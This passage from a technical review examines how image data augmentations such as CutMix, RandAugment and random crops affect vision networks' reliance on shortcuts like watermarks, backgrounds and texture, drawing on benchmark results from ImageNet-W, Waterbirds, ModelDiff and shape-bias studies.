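| Augmentation | Watermark gap, full training | Carton gap, full training | Watermark gap, last layer only | Carton gap, last layer only |
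|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −26.7 | +40 | −25.4 | +30 |
| Mixup | −18.6 | +38 | −24.9 | +34 |
| Cutout | −18.0 | +32 | −25.1 | +32 |
| AugMix | −16.8 | +36 | −23.4 | +38 |
| CutMix | −14.8 | +22 | −25.8 | +32 |

With full training, all four augmentations reduced both gaps. With only the last layer retrained, the watermark gap hardly changed and the carton gap grew, but only by the equivalent of one to four images. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each carton image accounts for two percentage points.

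The figures for full training are also uncertain. The paper's appendix lists networks with the same ordinary accuracy and carton gaps but gives watermark gaps of −12.3 for Mixup, −16.3 for Cutout and −19.5 for CutMix. Augmentation helps in both versions, but Mixup and CutMix swap places, so the results do not support a ranking.

The difference between the two kinds of training suggests that augmentation acts mainly while the network is learning its features. The last layer only weights and adds up the features the earlier layers extract. After standard training, those layers already detect the watermark, and distorting the pictures then cannot change what they detect. This agrees with the theory of Shen and colleagues, in which augmentation changes the order in which a network learns features.

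Another possibility is that retraining barely changed the last layer, because Li and colleagues started from its existing weights and chose the learning rate that gave the best ordinary accuracy. But a result from the same setup counts against this. When they added random watermarks to the training pictures, retraining the last layer reduced the watermark gap to −5.8 and the carton gap to +14. The layer could therefore learn to disregard the watermark when pictures of other classes also had it. AugMix and Cutout don't add watermarks to pictures of other classes, so they leave the watermark just as predictive. They do make it less available, but availability matters less once the features are fixed.

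Freezing the earlier layers mattered on UrbanCars too. Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble method trains a separate last layer for each targeted augmentation and estimates which one to rely on for each image. The combined gap was −5.9 when they trained the whole network this way, but −43.3 when they froze the earlier layers.

Part of the improvement from full training may have other causes. The networks' ordinary accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 78.5%, and the choice of network also affects the watermark gap. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, had an accuracy of 75.9% and a watermark gap of only −8.7.

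CutMix and AugMix also slightly increased the loss of accuracy on ImageNet pictures with swapped backgrounds, from 5.5 points after standard training to 6.3 and 6.4 respectively. With Mixup the loss was 5.1 points.

### Measuring what the network has learned

A network may know what a bird looks like and still classify pictures by their backgrounds. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, separated these two things with a method from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022):

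1. Train a network in the usual way and discard its last layer.
2. Take held-out images in which every combination of class and shortcut is equally common.
3. Train a new last layer on the network's features for those images.
4. Measure worst-group accuracy on the test set.

In step 2, the shortcut no longer predicts the label, so the new layer has to use the core feature. High accuracy in step 4 means the features contain enough information about the core feature.

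Izmailov and colleagues used four image datasets. In Waterbirds, only 56 of about 4,800 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and 94% of the blond people are women. The third dataset contains satellite pictures of buildings and land use from different parts of the world. The fourth contains chest X-rays. Its task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut is the drain used to treat it.

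On Waterbirds, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, and retraining the last layer raised this to 91.1%. Group DRO, which uses shortcut labels to minimise the error of the worst group, reached 90.7% before retraining and 89.9% after. The standard model had therefore learned the birds' features about as well as the group DRO model had, but gave too much weight to the background. The pattern was similar on the other datasets.

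The next table compares augmentations by the same measure. Random erasing blanks out a rectangle, much like Cutout. The X-ray figures are worst-group AUC times 100. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a sick patient's scan above a healthy one's.

| Augmentation | Waterbirds | CelebA | Satellite pictures | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 88 | 42 | 68 |
| Crops and flips | 89 | 88 | 42 | 70 |
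| Mixup, crops and flips | 90 | 90 | 30 | 72 |
| Random erasing | 87 | 89 | 43 | 75 |
| AugMix | 91 | 90 | 43 | 74 |

In Izmailov and colleagues' own figures, random erasing scored a point higher than AugMix on the X-rays and tied with it on the satellite pictures, although they write that AugMix was best on every dataset. The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are small. Crops and flips scored 89 on Waterbirds here and 91.1 in the main comparison, so a two-point difference means little.

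The large effects were on the other two datasets. Mixup lowered accuracy on the satellite images by 12 points, which Izmailov and colleagues attribute to the images' fine detail. Every augmentation helped on the X-rays, by 2 to 7 points.

They also suggest that random erasing did badly on Waterbirds because a rectangle can hide a small bird completely but only part of the background. When they trained the new last layer to recognise the background instead of the bird, accuracy was 91.8% with random erasing and 91.4% with no augmentation. The difference is very small but in the direction they expected.

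The abstract of a workshop version of *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* lists augmentation, architecture and pretraining as the choices that largely affect feature quality. The abstract of the conference version lists only architecture and pretraining, and that version concludes that augmentation is generally unnecessary for strong results except on the X-rays.

Waterbirds is a poor test of this question because the networks had already been trained on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% once it had a new last layer, so augmentation could add little to the features it already had. Satellite pictures and X-rays look less like ImageNet, so the network had more to learn from them and augmentation made more difference, sometimes helping and sometimes hurting. This fits the ImageNet-W results, although Izmailov and colleagues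 did not test RandAugment either.

Good accuracy after retraining does not prove that the network has stopped using the shortcut. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found a similar improvement on Waterbirds, from 72.9% to 92.6%, and questioned whether retraining had removed all the unwanted features from the network's decisions.

### Recent results on several shortcuts

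Zhao and colleagues repeated part of this comparison in 2025 with a large vision transformer pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on images with class-linked watermarks and tested it on images with changed backgrounds, textures and watermarks. CutMix lowered accuracy on all six changed test sets, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Mixup, Cutout and AugMix changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points in either direction.

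The researchers' own method, MiMu, raised accuracy on the same tests by 1.9 to 6.8 points. It first trains a network with an extra penalty on confident mistakes. It then trains a second network to imitate the first while randomly hiding 10% to 20% of the positions in the second network's attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different patches. This hiding resembles Cutout but takes place inside the network.

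UrbanCars remains a standard test of this problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) evaluates vision-language models on UrbanCars and CelebA, and describes UrbanCars as much harder. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) objects that such benchmarks cover few shortcuts, involve narrow tasks and assume the shortcuts are known in advance. The best vision-language model scored only 37.9% on that paper's own, broader benchmark.

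*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, November 2026) reports the following worst-group accuracies for ResNet-50. Peel is Alavi's method, which finds edits that change a shortcut and retrains the network on edited pictures.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.1% | 44.8% | 20.0% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 87.6% | 80.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
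| Peel with exact edits | 94.0% | – | 94.1% |
| Peel with AI-generated edits | 80.0% | 42.8% | 72.0% |

Exact edits are possible only when the pictures are composites, as in Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Generated edits often failed to change the shortcut.

Last-layer retraining did much worse on UrbanCars in the earlier study by Li and colleagues, with an accuracy of only 44.5% when both cues were wrong. They retrained the layer on a balanced part of the training set, which can contain no more than 80 images because the two smallest groups have 10 each. The small size of this set probably explains much of the difference.

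### Why removing one shortcut can expose another

Alavi also proposes a theory of the Whac-A-Mole effect, based on a simple linear model. Each cue has a salience, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of training pictures in which the cue matches the label. The network adds the saliences of the cues that point to the correct class and subtracts those of the cues that point to the wrong one. It classifies the picture correctly if the total is above zero. An edit that randomises a cue in training reduces that cue's salience to zero.

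As an illustration, suppose the shape of the car indicates the class 90% of the time, and the background and object 95% each. Their saliences are 2.2, 2.9 and 2.9. For pictures in which the car's shape points to the right class, the totals are as follows:

| Cues that are wrong | No edits | Object randomised | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Object only | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
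| Both | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

Without edits, a correct object cancels out a wrong background, so the car determines the prediction. Once training has randomised the object, nothing offsets the background, and the network misclassifies these pictures. The lowest total still rises, from −3.7 to −0.7. Alavi proves that in this model, randomising more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in particular groups.

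The theory could explain why CutMix reduced the object gap and increased the background gap. It cannot explain why accuracy also fell from 28% to 10% when both cues were wrong, because in this model an augmentation that only weakened shortcuts could not lower that accuracy. CutMix must also have strengthened the background cue or weakened the car features, which supports the explanation based on area.

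Alavi tested the theory on a version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut, a semi-transparent watermark. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was wrong. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was wrong. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and 98.2% with both randomised.

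These edits changed a shortcut in every training picture, whereas random augmentation leaves the shortcut intact in many of them. When Alavi edited only half the training examples in a simulation, the shortcuts kept some of their weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses in particular groups occurred. Random augmentation may therefore have smaller benefits and milder side effects.

Randomly chosen edits were much less effective than the right ones. On the same version of Waterbirds, Alavi's library of edits included background swaps, watermark changes, ordinary flips, crops and colour changes, and a harmful edit that replaced the bird with one from the other class but kept the label. Random edits from this library gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.3%, an improvement about a third as large as Peel's.

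Alavi's results also support the idea that the last layer can only use what the earlier layers have learned. On Waterbirds, with a pretrained network, applying Peel to the last layer alone gave 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. In another experiment, Alavi trained a network from scratch on pictures of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts. Retraining the last layer then gave only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for the whole network, because the network had never learned to recognise the animals during its original training.

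The harmful edit is an extreme case of augmentation that damages the core feature. When Alavi randomised only the background and replaced the bird in 5% of the edited pictures, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, because the watermark still predicted the label in those pictures but the bird did not. With both shortcuts randomised, the network tolerated more of these errors. Random distortions seldom turn one bird into another, but a crop that removes the bird can do similar harm.

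## Comparisons of what models rely on with and without augmentation

Researchers have to know a shortcut in advance to build a benchmark for it, such as UrbanCars. Without that knowledge, they can train two sets of networks that differ only in augmentation and look for cues that one set uses more than the other. This comparison can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected, including some that augmentation strengthens.

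### Comparing networks through their training images

Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, start from the idea that networks using different cues also depend on different training images. A network that recognises cats by their fur depends on training pictures with similar fur, while one that uses outlines depends on pictures with a similar pose. The method works as follows:

1. **Measure the effect of each training image.** Train many networks, each on a random half of the training set. For each test image, fit a linear formula that predicts how strongly a network favours the correct class from the training images it saw. The formula has one weight per training image. Do this separately with and without augmentation.
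2. **Remove what the two sets share.** For each test image, scale both lists of weights to length 1 and compute r = a − (a · b)b, where a is the list with augmentation and b the list without it.
3. **Find common patterns.** Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the remainders r of all test images. Each direction is a weighted combination of training images that should matter more with augmentation than without.
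4. **Guess the feature.** Look at the test images that align best with a direction and work out what they have in common.
5. **Test the guess.** Add the feature to test images and compare how much the predictions of the two sets of networks change.

Suppose there are only two training images, a spider on a leaf and a spider on a web. For some test image, their weights are (0.6, 0.8) with augmentation and (1, 0) without. The shared part is (0.6, 0). Subtracting it from the weights with augmentation leaves (0, 0.8), so the difference comes entirely from the image with the web. Swapping the two sets of weights in this calculation finds features that matter more without augmentation.

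The last step, adding the common feature to other images, provides the causal evidence. Someone looking at a group of similar pictures could easily pick out the wrong feature, but adding it would then have little effect.

### Spider webs and polka dots

Shah and colleagues applied the method to Living17, a set of 88,400 ImageNet training images in 17 classes of living things. To estimate the weights, they trained about 120,000 ResNet-18 networks with horizontal flips and random resized crops, and about 120,000 with no augmentation. Augmentation raised average test accuracy from 81% to 89%.

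One direction corresponded to pictures of spiders with a web in the background. When Shah and colleagues laid a web pattern over test images, average confidence in the label "spider" rose by 15% for networks trained with augmentation and by 1% for those trained without it. Elsewhere the paper gives the first figure as 11% or 13%, but the second is always 1%.

A second direction led to salamanders with yellow spots. Adding yellow polka dots raised confidence in "salamander" by 14% with augmentation and 2% without. Making either pattern more visible widened the gap. The web is clearly a shortcut, whereas the spots belong to the animal and can be useful evidence. However, a network that relies on the spots may also classify a spotted cloth as a salamander.

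According to the appendix text, networks became more sensitive to both patterns as the smallest permitted crop shrank from the whole image to 8% of it, but the caption of the accompanying figure states the opposite. The text is probably right, because the networks with crops down to 8% were also the sensitive ones in the main experiment.

A likely cause is that a small crop of a spider photo can show only the web but keep the label "spider", just as a crop of a cow photo can show only grass. If crop areas are spread evenly between 8% and 100% of the picture, about 18% of crops show less than a quarter of it.

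Part of the gap may have another explanation. Cropping enlarges webs by different amounts, so it may teach a network to recognise an artificial web pattern that a network trained without augmentation would miss, even though the latter might still rely on webs as they appear in photographs. However, Shah and colleagues also found that training images with web-like patterns strongly influenced predictions on the web pictures only when the network was trained with augmentation, which suggests that the networks did learn different things.

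This experiment compared only one augmentation pipeline, flips and crops, with no augmentation, so it provides little evidence about RandAugment. Testing more pipelines would take a lot of compute because each one requires training thousands of new networks, although on Waterbirds a tenth of the usual number gave similar weights.

### Texture against shape

Other researchers choose the cues beforehand and measure how much each network uses them. The best-known test (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*) uses pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The researchers made 1,280 of these images by combining 160 pictures of objects in 16 categories with 48 pictures of textures. They used style transfer, which redraws one image in the visual style of another.

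The score, called shape bias, uses only the answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other convolutional networks. ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 81% when Geirhos and colleagues trained it on a version of ImageNet in which each picture had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so its architecture did not make a low shape bias unavoidable.

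*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* used this test to compare augmentations. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith first trained four networks on ImageNet with either random crops as small as 8% of the image or centre crops.

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | Accuracy, random crops | Accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
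| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Random crops raised both accuracy and reliance on texture in all four networks. Increasing the smallest permitted crop in steps from 8% to 64% raised ResNet-50's shape bias and lowered its accuracy.

They then added other operations to half of the training images. The centre-crop networks in this second table trained without flips.

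| Added operation | Shape bias, random crops | Accuracy, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | Accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 76.6% | 25.2% | 69.7% |
| Rotation by 90°, 180° or 270° | 19.4% | 75.7% | 19.1% | 70.7% |
| Cutout | 21.4% | 76.9% | 20.3% | 71.5% |
| Blur | 25.2% | 75.8% | 29.6% | 68.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 33.3% | 69.9% |
| Random noise | 30.7% | 75.6% | 42.2% | 67.7% |

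Operations that change how surfaces look increased shape bias, and colour distortion did so without reducing accuracy. Rotation and Cutout had little effect on shape bias with random crops and reduced it with centre crops. RandAugment contains both kinds of operation, so these results don't show what its overall effect would be.

The effects were cumulative. Random crops, colour distortion, blur and noise together gave a shape bias of 36.1%. Raising the minimum crop size to 64% of the image increased it to 48.7%, applying the operations to more images increased it to 55.2%, and training three times as long increased it to 62.2%. By then, ordinary accuracy had fallen from 76.6% to 71.1%, but accuracy on hand-drawn sketches had risen from 22.4% to 30.5%.

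Shape bias can also rise without this loss. In a separate comparison, a supervised ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR's crops, colour distortion and blur had a shape bias of 40.4% and an accuracy of 76.3%, compared with 21.9% and 75.8% for the ordinary supervised network. The augmented network also used SimCLR's long training schedule, so augmentation may not explain the whole difference.

### The dispute over texture bias

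Several later papers question whether the test measures texture bias. One objection is that style transfer spreads texture across the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture increased as a white background was gradually replaced with the original textured one.

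Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the texture images also contain colours and small pieces of shape, and that people in the original study answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape. Their test instead weakens one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measures how much accuracy remains. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the squares, using a 3×3 grid to disrupt the overall shape and a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

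The table shows each model's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on the original pictures. The plain training recipe for ResNet-50 used only random crops and flips, while the modern one included RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and random erasing.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
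| ResNet-50, plain recipe | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3, with RandAugment | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that modern training can greatly reduce this reliance. But their test weakened the cues unequally. By the paper's measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6×6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. A larger fall in accuracy after shuffling is therefore weak evidence that the networks relied more on local shape than on texture.

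The gain from the modern recipe is also hard to attribute to augmentation, because the recipe used 600 passes through the data instead of 100, a different optimiser and other regularisation. Such settings alone can change which cues a network relies on. When Shah and colleagues changed only the learning rate and batch size on CIFAR-10, a small pattern of rectangles raised confidence in "truck" by 7% in one set of networks and 2% in the other.

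RandAugment does not guarantee the gain. MobileNetV3 was trained with it, as well as Mixup and random erasing, yet kept less accuracy than the plain ResNet-50 in every column. CutMix may matter more. Of the eight convolutional networks that Burgert and colleagues tested, the four trained with CutMix kept 44% to 65% of their accuracy when shuffling disrupted local shape, and the other four kept 22% to 42%. Part of this advantage may come from practice with abrupt straight edges, which appear in both CutMix and shuffled pictures. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this kind of overlap. When they drew the edges of an 8×8 grid onto unshuffled pictures as a control, the plain ResNet-50 kept only 54% of its accuracy.

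Both tests may also miss how much a network uses each cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gives the shape answer for 8% of images and the texture answer for 2% gets the same shape bias as one that gives them for 80% and 20%. They also object to limiting the answers to 16 categories. ImageNet networks recognised the shape in 20% of the mixed images with that limit, but in only 4% with all 1,000 labels. Many textures were also hard for people to recognise. Kim and colleagues therefore built a set of 6,000 images with separate, clearly recognisable shape and texture cues, and score each cue on its own.

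These objections weaken the claim that networks generally rely more on texture than on shape, but they matter less for comparisons between augmentations. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested every network on the same images, so an excess of texture in those images cannot by itself explain why one network used texture more than another. Over their full series of changes, shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of all images and texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%, so the higher shape bias reflects both more shape answers and fewer texture answers. It is still unclear whether training on small crops increases reliance on texture specifically or on local detail in general, since a small crop preserves local shapes such as an ear as well as textures such as fur.

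Whether a model should rely less on texture or colour depends on the task. Among networks that Burgert and colleagues trained with only crops and flips, those for satellite pictures relied most on texture and those for medical images most on colour. Fields and houses in satellite pictures often differ in texture, and colour can matter for diagnosis, so strong augmentation that disrupts these cues could remove core features.

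### Sixteen ways in which photographs differ

*ImageNet-X* asks which kinds of photograph a network gets wrong, without adding anything to the images. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, had annotators compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical images of its class. The annotators marked how the image differed, using sixteen factors such as pose, background, colour, lighting, size and whether something blocked the object. The researchers then chose one main factor for each image and calculated an error ratio:

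error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / error rate on all images.

If a network is wrong on 20% of all images and 30% of unusually dark ones, the ratio for darkness is 1.5.

Across 2,200 models, the ratios were similar regardless of architecture or training method. Models had the most trouble with unusual textures, unusual subtypes of a class and blocked objects. Models trained with methods meant to improve robustness, including CutMix and AutoAugment, did not do significantly better on individual factors than other models of similar overall accuracy.

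These models differed in many ways, so Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 repeatedly, changing only the strength of one augmentation and the random seed.

| Stronger augmentation | Error ratio improved for | Error ratio worsened for |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops, from the whole image down to 8% | Pose, partly visible objects, pattern | Subtype, small objects, background |
| Colour changes, including greyscale and solarize | Colour, darkness, large objects | Pose |
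| Blur | Texture, subtype, colour | Pose |

Some of these effects are easy to explain. Cropping gives the model practice with partly visible objects, but it often removes a small object and leaves only the background. That would also encourage reliance on the background, as with the spider webs, but the background ratio stayed close to 1, so the effect was small. It is less clear why colour changes and blur made objects in unusual poses harder to recognise.

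An error ratio can get worse even when the network makes fewer errors. Suppose augmentation lowers the error rate from 25% to 20% overall and from 35% to 30% on small objects. The ratio for small objects then rises from 1.4 to 1.5. A ratio can also improve while errors increase, if augmentation lowers overall accuracy. The table therefore shows how errors shifted between kinds of image, which may differ from how accuracy changed on each kind.

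Some factors also have few images. Darkness was the main factor for only 123 images and unusual brightness for 45, compared with 14,743 for background. An error on a picture with an unusual background doesn't prove that the network used the background, because the picture may be difficult for other reasons. Adding a web to an image and changing nothing else is a more direct test of a shortcut.

### How accuracy and reliance can rise together

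Augmentation can help a network recognise both the object and the shortcut. Random crops show spiders at more sizes and positions, which makes spiders easier to learn according to the theory of Shen and colleagues, but the crops do the same for webs, which are the shortcut.

An invented example shows what this can do to test accuracy. Of 100 test pictures of spiders, 60 include a web:

| | Recognised with a web | Recognised without a web | Total |
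|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 75 |
| With augmentation | 57 of 60 (95%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 89 |

The network with augmentation is more accurate on both kinds of picture, by 14 points overall. But it is 15 points more accurate when there is a web than when there isn't, whereas the network without augmentation is equally accurate either way. It may also label a fly caught in a web as a spider, but these 100 pictures cannot show whether it does.

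This kind of reliance raises ordinary test accuracy as long as the test images contain the same association. The webs in Living17 appear in both the training and test images, unlike ImageNet's carton watermark, so relying on them helps. An average over all classes can also hide losses in the classes that cropping harms.

The same reasoning applies to stronger pipelines, but none of these studies isolated the effect of RandAugment. Its colour operations might reduce reliance on a coloured background but leave the lines of a web easy to see. To find out, researchers would have to train networks with the same crops, flips and schedule, add RandAugment to half of them, and test both sets on images with added webs or similar cues.

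## How average accuracy changes with augmentation strength

Stronger augmentation hides more of a shortcut, but also more of the object. Developers usually choose the strength that gives the highest accuracy on ordinary test images. As strength increases, this accuracy tends to rise and then fall. The fall may mean that the core features have become too hard to learn, or that the network has lost a shortcut that helps on ordinary test images, which contain the same shortcuts as the training images. Average accuracy can also hide losses in individual classes, which *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) attributes partly to ambiguous labels.

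### RandAugment at increasing strength

Cubuk and colleagues trained Wide-ResNets, a type of convolutional network, at seven widths on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They applied one augmentation operation to each image, at magnitudes from 0 to 30. The best magnitude rose steadily with network width.

The table shows accuracy with each dataset's default changes and with RandAugment at the best settings they found.

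| Dataset | Network | Default | RandAugment | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-28-2 (narrow) | 94.9% | 95.8% | N = 3, M = 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 (wide) | 96.1% | 97.3% | N = 3, M = 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 75.4% | 78.3% | N = 1, M = 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 81.2% | 83.3% | N = 2, M = 14 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 77.6% | N = 2, M = 9 |
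| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B5 | 83.2% | 83.9% | N = 2 or 3, M = 17 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B7 (largest) | 84.0% | 85.0% | N = 2, M = 28 |

On each dataset, larger networks did best with stronger distortion. On ImageNet, the larger networks also used larger images, 600 pixels wide for EfficientNet-B7 and 224 for ResNet-50, so network size may not be the only cause. AutoAugment, whose strength is fixed, raised accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on EfficientNet-B5 and 0.4 on B7.

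With 1,000 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, smaller training sets gained more from augmentation (up to 3.0 points, against 1.5), but their best magnitude was lower. The lower magnitude was less expected, because small datasets overfit more easily and so might seem to need stronger distortion. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that strong distortion leaves too little signal relative to noise when there are few images. Similarly, the linear classifier of Shen and colleagues can still learn a feature that survives in half as many copies if it has four times as many images.

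RandAugment does not always improve accuracy. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), it raised accuracy by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.4 on CIFAR-100, but lowered it by 0.6 on ImageNet. The ImageNet baseline was only 69.5%, which suggests a small network, and the distortion may have been too strong for a network of that size. The CIFAR-10 gain is larger than in the table above partly because the baseline was lower, at 90.3%.

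Wei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Circumventing Outliers of AutoAugment with Knowledge Distillation*, trained EfficientNet-B0, a much smaller model than B7, on ImageNet at a range of augmentation magnitudes. As magnitude increased, accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell, and at magnitude 36 it was lower than with no such augmentation. Training loss rose with magnitude, so the network went from overfitting the original images to being unable to fit the distorted ones.

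### Affinity and diversity

Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, proposed two measures to explain why some distortions help and others hurt:

- **Affinity** is the accuracy of a model trained on clean images when tested on augmented validation images, minus its accuracy on the clean ones. If the model scores 90% on clean images and 72% on augmented ones, affinity is −18 points. A value near zero means that the model still recognises the images.
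- **Diversity** is the average training loss at the end of training with the augmentation. A higher value means that the augmented data are harder to fit.

They measured affinity and diversity for 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, mostly single operations at different settings. Neither measure on its own predicted accuracy. Rotating half the CIFAR-10 images by 45 degrees had an affinity below −15 points, yet it raised accuracy by more than 2 points. But when diversity was similar, augmentations with higher affinity did better, and when affinity was similar, more diverse augmentations generally did better. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024), which defines affinity as a ratio instead of a difference, reports that augmentations with high values of both also did better in later experiments.

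Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested the trade-off within a single operation by rotating between 10% and 90% of the images by 60 degrees. As the share grew, affinity fell linearly, while accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at intermediate affinity and diversity.

The benefit depended on varying the distortions. Distorting each image once and reusing the result throughout training lowered accuracy below the clean model's for almost every augmentation.

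Affinity can mislead when the goal is to remove shortcuts, because it depends on what the clean model has learned. Suppose the model recognises cows mainly by green grass. Changing the colours leaves the cow recognisable to a person but causes many errors in the model, so the operation has low affinity. Choosing operations for high affinity would therefore favour those that leave the shortcut intact. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues warn that augmentation may amplify biases in the data or the model.

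### How many photographs an augmentation is worth

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, compared augmentation with collecting more photographs. They used CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but nearly 200,000 training images. First they trained ResNet-18 without augmentation on sets of different sizes, to find the accuracy f(x) that x photographs give. If a network trained with augmentation on x photographs reaches accuracy a, the augmentation is worth

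f⁻¹(a) − x

extra photographs. The table gives f⁻¹(a)/x, the total as a multiple of the original 48,000 photographs. The first three columns of figures are for networks that saw only a fixed number of distorted versions of each photograph. In the last column, the distortion changed every time.

| Augmentation | One version | Two versions | Four versions | New each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 0.99 | 1.55 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
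| Small crops | 0.98 | 1.90 | 2.36 | 2.59 |
| Crops and flips | 0.99 | 1.93 | 2.94 | 3.79 |
| Colour changes | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| TrivialAugment | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.23 | 2.12 |
| RandAugment | 0.88 | 1.49 | 1.91 | 2.49 |
| RandAugment, crops and flips | 0.84 | 1.71 | 2.65 | about 4 |

Training on 48,000 photographs with RandAugment gave about the same average accuracy as training on 120,000 without augmentation. Small crops alone had a slightly larger effect. The full combination of augmentations matched the accuracy from four times as many unaugmented photographs, but that is the upper limit of the reference data, so the true figure is uncertain.

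The column for one version comes closest to showing the damage from distortion alone, because replacing each photograph with a single distorted copy adds no variety. RandAugment did as much damage as removing 12% of the photographs, and TrivialAugment did as much as removing 28%. With crops and flips, using two versions of each photograph was equivalent to having nearly twice as many photographs, which agrees with the finding by Shen and colleagues that a mildly altered copy is almost as useful as a new image.

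Colour changes and blur never made up for the accuracy they lost, even when they varied each time. Both can weaken a shortcut, as the earlier experiments with contrastive learning and shape bias showed, but accuracy on an ordinary test set doesn't measure that. The loss also depends on the test images. On CIFAR-10's own test images, which were processed slightly differently, blur had a value of 1.40 and RandAugment about 4.

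Geiping and colleagues also found that the benefit of strong policies such as TrivialAugment faded fastest as the dataset grew, while flips remained useful up to an estimated 350,000 photographs. This is compatible with the finding that larger datasets need stronger distortion, because the best magnitude can rise while the gain from using it shrinks. Geiping and colleagues kept the strength fixed and measured the gain, and Cubuk and colleagues also found smaller gains on larger datasets.

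The two studies also covered different ranges of dataset size. Cubuk and colleagues used subsets of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and the best magnitude may stop rising beyond that size. Geiping and colleagues kept the number of training steps constant, so the network trained on each photograph about 160 times in a set of 48,000 but only 40 times in a set of 192,000. Repeating each photograph fewer times reduces overfitting, so there is less for augmentation to prevent.

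### When the label no longer fits the image

Vertical shifts can make a label wrong, as can crops that leave only the grass in a cow picture. Wei and colleagues give the example of a bee near the top of a picture, which a shift can push out of the frame.

Contrastive learning has a similar limit, although it uses no labels. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports only 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with crops that kept at least 99% of each image. Accuracy was low because few images had views that resembled another image's. Very strong crops gave 29%. At that strength, 87.6% of the links between images with similar views joined images from different classes.

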